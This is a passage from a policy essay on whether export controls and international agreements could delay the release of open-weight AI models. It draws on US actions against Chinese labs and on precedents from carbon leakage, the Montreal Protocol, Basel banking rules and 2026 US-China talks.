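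The threat returned in July, shortly before Moonshot published Kimi K3. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table", and a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. According to Uren, a source close to the administration told Axios that every three to five months, leading American laboratories or their allies ask the administration to ban open-weight models. By mid-October, the government had not added any open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026). The Commerce Department added seven companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand in November, but the reason was the risk that they would divert advanced chips, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026).

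The list restricts what Americans supply to a company. Downloading free weights sends the developer nothing, so a listing alone would not make the download illegal. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has been on the list since January 2025 and has kept releasing open-weight models. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest one could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The listing may have delayed this, but it didn't prevent it.

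Cutting off computing power may do more. Chinese laboratories have used advanced American chips without importing them, by training models in other countries' data centres. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to restrict this access by requiring licences. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to people familiar with the matter quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

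If an American model were equally likely to appear at any point between two Moonshot releases, the average wait for Moonshot's next model would be half the interval. Doubling the interval from six months to twelve would raise that wait from three months to six, assuming that the next model was good enough and no other laboratory published first. Normally another laboratory might well publish first, but this rule affects all the Chinese laboratories at once, which weakens the main reason to expect short delays, that many developers are trying independently.

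Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, its next flagship model. One of the newspaper's sources attributed the delay partly to American companies' better defences against distillation, and said the new chip rule could push the launch into 2027. The account comes from anonymous sources, and laboratories miss deadlines for many reasons. If the account is right, it supports the view that Chinese developers rely significantly on American models.

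Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints, and computing power looks like the best candidate. Foreign firms want it and can't easily replace it, as with access to American securities under FATCA. A contributor to Just Security is more pessimistic and expects such controls to cause a delay at most, because developers worldwide now build on one another's open releases. That would still have some value for a restriction whose benefit is itself a delay.

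But developers can adapt to a shortage of chips, as Americans with hidden accounts adapted to FATCA by buying houses and art. On 23 November, four days after the chip rule took effect, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large. If that is right, Z.ai can publish stronger weights without the computing power that GLM-5.5, with about three trillion parameters, was going to need.

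## International agreements, and how many countries would have to join

A government that can't control a foreign developer can try to persuade the developer's own government to adopt the same restriction. Each country that joins leaves one fewer place for the restricted activity to go. Climate economists have estimated how much an additional member helps, and their estimates depend heavily on which country joins.

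### What an extra member does to carbon leakage

In the forecasts that Chen and colleagues compared, leakage rates were about 4.7 percentage points lower for each additional 10% of world emissions that a carbon market covered. At that rate, adding countries that produce another 19% of world emissions would reduce leakage about as much as anti-leakage measures, such as border charges and subsidies for home production, did in the same comparison.

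Countries differ widely around that average. Paroussos, Fragkos and colleagues (2015), in *Assessment of carbon leakage through the industry channel*, used a model of the world economy to forecast leakage from EU climate policy between 2015 and 2050. The leakage rate was about 28% with the EU acting alone, 25% if the United States joined, and 3% if China joined instead. Chen and colleagues describe these figures as leakage through lost competitiveness, while Paroussos and colleagues describe the 28% as total leakage.

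China emits roughly 30% of the world's greenhouse gases and the United States about 11%. Going by Chen and colleagues' average, China's entry should reduce leakage by about 14 points and America's by about five. In the model, China's entry reduced it by 25 points and America's by three. Paroussos and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of China's market and the amount of energy its industry uses. When European steel becomes more expensive, China can supply much of the replacement, which it makes using a lot of coal. This would still be true if twenty small countries joined the EU, because Chinese factories could supply their customers too.

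Fuel exporters also matter for reasons beyond their own emissions. Chen and colleagues cite work by Boeters and Bollen, who found that including these countries in a climate agreement is crucial for limiting leakage through world energy prices. An exporter inside the agreement can presumably leave fuel in the ground instead of selling it cheaply to countries outside.

All of these figures are forecasts. To see what agreements do in practice, we have to look at ones that governments have actually signed.

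### How the Montreal Protocol made staying out costly

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators, spray cans and insulating foam. They damage the ozone layer, which shields life from ultraviolet light. In 1987 about two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited how much CFC each member could produce and consume. It could take effect only after at least 11 countries, together accounting for two-thirds of world consumption, had ratified it. Countries that used little CFC therefore could not have brought it into force by themselves, even if many of them had ratified it.

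A chemical company could have responded by building its next CFC plant in a country that had not joined. The Protocol's trade rules removed most of the reason to do so:

1. From 1990, members could not import CFCs from non-members.
2. From 1993, members could not export CFCs to non-members.
3. Also from 1993, members could not import refrigerators, air conditioners and certain other products containing CFCs from non-members.

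Members also considered banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with the chemicals. They decided this was impractical.

Non-member countries that had no CFC plant lost their suppliers, and those that had one lost their foreign customers. Each country that joined shrank the market outside the agreement, which gave the remaining countries a stronger reason to join.

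South Korea is the usual example of a country that joined the treaty because of its trade rules. It made CFCs and exported products containing them, and it joined in 1992. Taiwan is better evidence, because it followed the treaty's limits largely to protect its exports, even though it could not join and received no money from the treaty's fund.

Elsewhere it is hard to separate the effect of the trade rules from that of other incentives. Developing countries had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the richer members created a fund to pay their costs of switching to other chemicals. China and India had refused to join without financial help. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Companies such as DuPont were also starting to sell substitutes, which made compliance cheaper. The economist Scott Barrett argued in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) that the trade threat mattered because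 it was credible. Members lost little by refusing to trade CFCs with a few outsiders. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined.

Joining the Montreal Protocol did not guarantee compliance. All members had agreed to stop producing CFCs for most uses by 2010. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere had been falling only half as fast since 2012 as before. Somebody seemed to be releasing about 13,000 extra tonnes a year. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted Chinese foam makers, and 18 of 21 companies admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace at least 40% to 60% of the increase in emissions to eastern China.

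The Chinese government closed illegal plants, and by 2019 world emissions had fallen back to their earlier level. Detection had taken about six years but still helped, because the government could stop further production.

### Common rules for banks

Bank regulators had a similar worry, that a country with strict rules would lose business to one with lax rules. In 1988 a committee of regulators from about a dozen rich countries, meeting in Basel, agreed that international banks should have capital equal to at least 8% of their risk-adjusted assets. Each country writes the standard into its own law. The Basel accord is not a treaty, and the committee cannot punish a country that doesn't adopt it.

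One aim of the accord was to remove an advantage of Japanese banks, which had used cheap funding to win more than a third of international lending. John Wagster found in 1996 that shareholders in Japanese banks had gained about 32% from the events leading up to the accord, when they would be expected to lose if it had removed the advantage. The accord left regulators some freedom to decide what counted as capital, and Japan let its banks count part of the unrealised gains on shares they owned.

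The third version of the accord, from 2010, dealt with leakage. It introduced the countercyclical capital buffer, an extra capital requirement of up to 2.5% that a regulator can impose when lending is growing dangerously fast. When one country imposes the buffer, the reciprocity rule means other countries' regulators have to apply it to their own banks' loans there. If Britain sets the buffer at 2%, the German regulator applies 2% to German banks' British loans, whether the banks make them from Frankfurt or through a London branch. A German bank with a tenth of its relevant lending in Britain then needs extra capital of 0.2% of its risk-adjusted assets.

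Reciprocity would have covered the foreign branches that replaced about a third of the lending that British banks cut before 2008. Evidence on reciprocity's effect is limited because few countries used the buffer in its first years. David Chen and Christian Friedrich, economists at the Bank of Canada, found in 2021 that Canadian banks lent less freely to borrowers in countries that had raised their buffers. Reciprocity is meant to have this effect, but the study doesn't show how much leakage remained.

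Some leakage will remain because reciprocity is compulsory only up to 2.5%. It also doesn't cover lenders that aren't banks, or requirements that a regulator sets for individual banks, like the British ones before 2008.

Banks also differ in how they measure the same risk. In 2013 the Basel committee asked large banks to assess the same imaginary loans. A bank with a capital ratio of 10% under the typical assessment could have reported anything from 8% to 12% under its own. Governments that agreed to restrict models above a certain level of danger would face the same problem if each tested its own developers' models.

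### Which countries would have to agree about weights

In late 2026, only two countries have developers at the frontier or within a few months of it. The United States has the best closed models and China has the best open ones, and together they have most of the known AI supercomputing power. Companies in France, Canada, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere also train large models, but Lambert's list of key open models contains no recent release from any of them.

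An agreement to limit weight releases delays a model's public availability only until a developer outside the agreement releases an equivalent. How much a country adds by joining therefore depends on when its developers would have published. In the invented example below, an American developer would publish a model in month 0 if there were no rule. Chinese developers could release an equivalent from month 2, a French developer in month 12 and a South Korean developer in month 14.

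| Members of the agreement | First release outside it | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| United States | China, month 2 | 2 months |
| United States and 50 countries without frontier developers | China, month 2 | 2 months |
| United States, France and South Korea | China, month 2 | 2 months |
| United States and China | France, month 12 | 12 months |
| United States, China and France | South Korea, month 14 | 14 months |

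If France joined an agreement to limit weight releases, it would add no delay until China had also joined, and then it would add two months, whereas any country that joins a carbon agreement and cuts its emissions helps a little. The 50 countries without frontier developers could still be useful members, because a developer might otherwise move to one of them.

An agreement between the United States and China would mainly hold back Chinese developers, since American companies already keep their best models private. If it had been in force in November, Moonshot could not have published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Amazon could not have filled the gap with Ergo on 1 December. The rest of the world would have had to wait for a developer in a third country to release a model. Since China would give up far more than the United States, it would probably want something in return, such as access to advanced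 chips.

The agreement could not withdraw models that are already public, including GLM-5.3, which can turn published security fixes into attacks. Unless it also limited hosted access, developers in third countries could keep training their models on answers from American and Chinese ones.

An agreement would also need more members over time. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost $125 million in two years and about $16 million in four, even if chips got no cheaper. Dozens of countries have companies or universities that could afford $16 million. The agreement could therefore still delay the newest capabilities after it could no longer keep older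 ones scarce.

### Seeing a breach and reversing it

Other governments would notice most breaches within hours. A developer that publishes weights usually wants people to use them, so it announces the release. A limit on publication is therefore much easier to monitor than a limit on training, because nobody would have to inspect data centres to detect a breach.

But a government can't recover a model's weights once they have been published or stolen. The Chinese authorities could close a foam factory after years of cheating and still prevent most of the harm it would have done. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, write that open-weight models "come with no undo button". A single illegal release or theft is therefore enough to end the delay. Suppose ten developers in the member countries each have a model above the limit, and each has a 5% chance per year of publishing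 it illegally or having it stolen. The chance that all ten models stay private for a year is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

Some breaches would be hard to attribute. A government that wanted the benefits of publication could allow an anonymous upload and call it theft. Comparing the file with the developer's hosted model might show where the weights came from, but not who released them.

Members would also have to agree, before a release, on whether a model exceeded the limit. A developer could believe its model was safe and learn otherwise only after others had fine-tuned it. Preventing this would require shared tests and access to unreleased models, which is more intrusive than watching for uploads.

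A breach need not end the agreement. It would make one level of capability public, but members could still hold back the next, more capable generation if they continued to trust one another. That gives them a reason to punish the offender and keep the agreement in force, as the members of the Montreal Protocol did after the CFC-11 case.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most developed proposal for getting countries to join is *International Governance of Civilian AI*, published in 2023 by Robert Trager and colleagues. They want governments to create an international organisation that would set standards for overseeing AI, check whether each country enforces them, and certify the countries that do. Each country would regulate its own companies.

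Members could enforce certification by refusing to import goods whose production relied on AI from uncertified countries, and by refusing to export advanced chips and other inputs to those countries. The plan resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, and Trager and colleagues also draw on the bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and measures against money laundering.

A bad international assessment can cost a country foreign capital. The Financial Action Task Force, an anti-money-laundering body, publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls. Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated in 2021 that being on the list reduced the flow of foreign capital into a country by an average of 7.6% of its GDP. The task force doesn't have to order anyone to stop investing, because banks and investors respond to the list on their own.

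Certification would restrict the release of weights indirectly. An import ban can't keep out a file, but a country that let its developers publish above the limit would risk losing chips and customers. Small countries with AI ambitions would take that threat seriously. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, needs American chips for its planned AI campus.

The threat is much less convincing against China. The United States already restricts chip sales to China, so it has less left to withhold. A ban on Chinese goods made with the help of AI would soon cover a large part of what Chinese factories export, and importers would suffer as well. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to give up trade in only a few chemicals and products, so carrying out the threat would cost them little. Certification is therefore more likely to help a US-China agreement spread to other countries than to bring China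 into an agreement.

### The talks of 2026

Governments discussed AI risks repeatedly in 2026, but none of the agreements they announced restricts the publication of weights. According to Stan (2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*), Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails at their May meeting in Beijing but signed nothing. In July, Li (2026, *US-China AI rivalry, part 1*) expected the next round of talks, in September, to cover the risks of open-source models.

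The only international text that deals directly with open models mostly favours them. At a meeting in Chengdu on 23 July, ministers from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC) encouraged support for open-source models that employ "strong security assurance through development and deployment" (APEC, 2026). The 21 economies behind the statement include the United States and China, according to The News International's *US, China agree on open-source AI security at APEC* (2026). Wei Sun, a Counterpoint Research analyst quoted in the article, thinks the wording helps governments that want to test and use open models but are hesitant about them.

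The condition could start a common standard, since a model arguably lacks strong security assurance if anyone can remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars. But the ministers did not define strong security assurance or create a way to check for it. They also acknowledged that members take different approaches to AI policy.

When Xi visited Washington in September, the two countries set up a regular dialogue on "super intelligence", the term they now use for AI, and agreed on a channel for reporting incidents. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not explain what would count as an incident. The channel could help the two governments respond to a dangerous release, but it would not prevent one. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward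 global governance". As the visit began, Hedlin (2026) complained in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the question of what to do about open-weight models had received surprisingly little attention.

The most relevant step came in November, before the leaders' third meeting, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the United States and China would share methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared methods would address the kind of problem that bank regulators found in 2013, when banks assessed the same loans differently. They would be useful for a later agreement on weights, but they don't commit either country to hold back a model that tests badly.

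When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later, Trump said that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails". In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) notes that China's published record of the meeting gives little further detail. The presidents expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, according to Ng (2026) in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

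*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Financial Times report that the European Union is pursuing a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. EU officials hope that the Democrats' victory in the US midterm elections will make agreement more likely. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, which several European groups have asked the EU to support. The US administration has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so neither plan is likely to include the United States soon.

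### Why China might agree, and why members might defect

China's government could stop its companies from publishing weights. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers that officials have so far considered the risk acceptable, and lists the benefits. Open models put Chinese technology into products around the world, bring start-ups attention, investors and staff, and undercut American companies' prices. They also suit laboratories that don't have enough chips to serve many customers themselves.

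Webster thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests could change Beijing's mind, but he doubts that fear of dissidents would, because the state already watches China's internet closely and the best models need expensive hardware. In October, two months after his article appeared, the Chinese government proposed a ban on exporting AI technology for writing malicious code. China may therefore come to favour limits on the same hacking skills that worry American regulators, even if it wants other capabilities to stay open. An agreement about a few dangerous capabilities would require China to give up much less than a general ban on publication would.

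Even after the United States and China had both joined, the incentives would differ from those of the Montreal Protocol. Each country that joined the Protocol shrank the market for CFCs made outside it, whereas each country that joined an agreement on weights would remove a competitor for the developers that remained outside. If American and Chinese laboratories stopped publishing, the best open model in the world might come from a company in Paris or Abu Dhabi, which would gain users and attention that it could not win today. That company would also attract engineers who wanted to keep publishing. Relocation, which matters little while Chinese laboratories publish freely, would then matter more.

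Opposition would also come from inside the member countries. In July, 32 technology companies and industry groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI, urged American policymakers not to restrict open weights prematurely. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) summarises their arguments, including that defenders need models comparable to the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. An international agreement would worsen both problems more than a national rule would, because defenders could no longer turn to a foreign open model.

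### Countries that rely on open models

Most countries have no developer near the frontier, and many use open models to avoid depending entirely on American or Chinese companies. Their governments could reasonably see an agreement between the United States and China as a way to protect those companies. Many governments already support open development. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, 64 signatories endorsed developing open-source AI for the public, according to Özcan and colleagues. The United States and Britain did not sign.

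The Montreal Protocol persuaded reluctant countries to join by offering them extra time to comply and money for substitutes. The closest substitute for a downloaded model is cheap access to a hosted one, but customers abroad have reason to distrust such access after the June order to Anthropic. Access would be worth more if several countries guaranteed it by treaty, or if a trusted body in each region could run the models on its own servers. But regional hosting would create more copies of the weights, giving thieves more opportunities to steal them.

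A second option is to publish the weights later. Özcan and colleagues propose that developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can deal with its risks. Members could combine this with a fixed deadline, for example by allowing publication after 12 months unless tests still showed a specific danger. Countries that rely on open models would then use older versions instead of losing access, and would have less reason to host a developer that wanted to publish at once.
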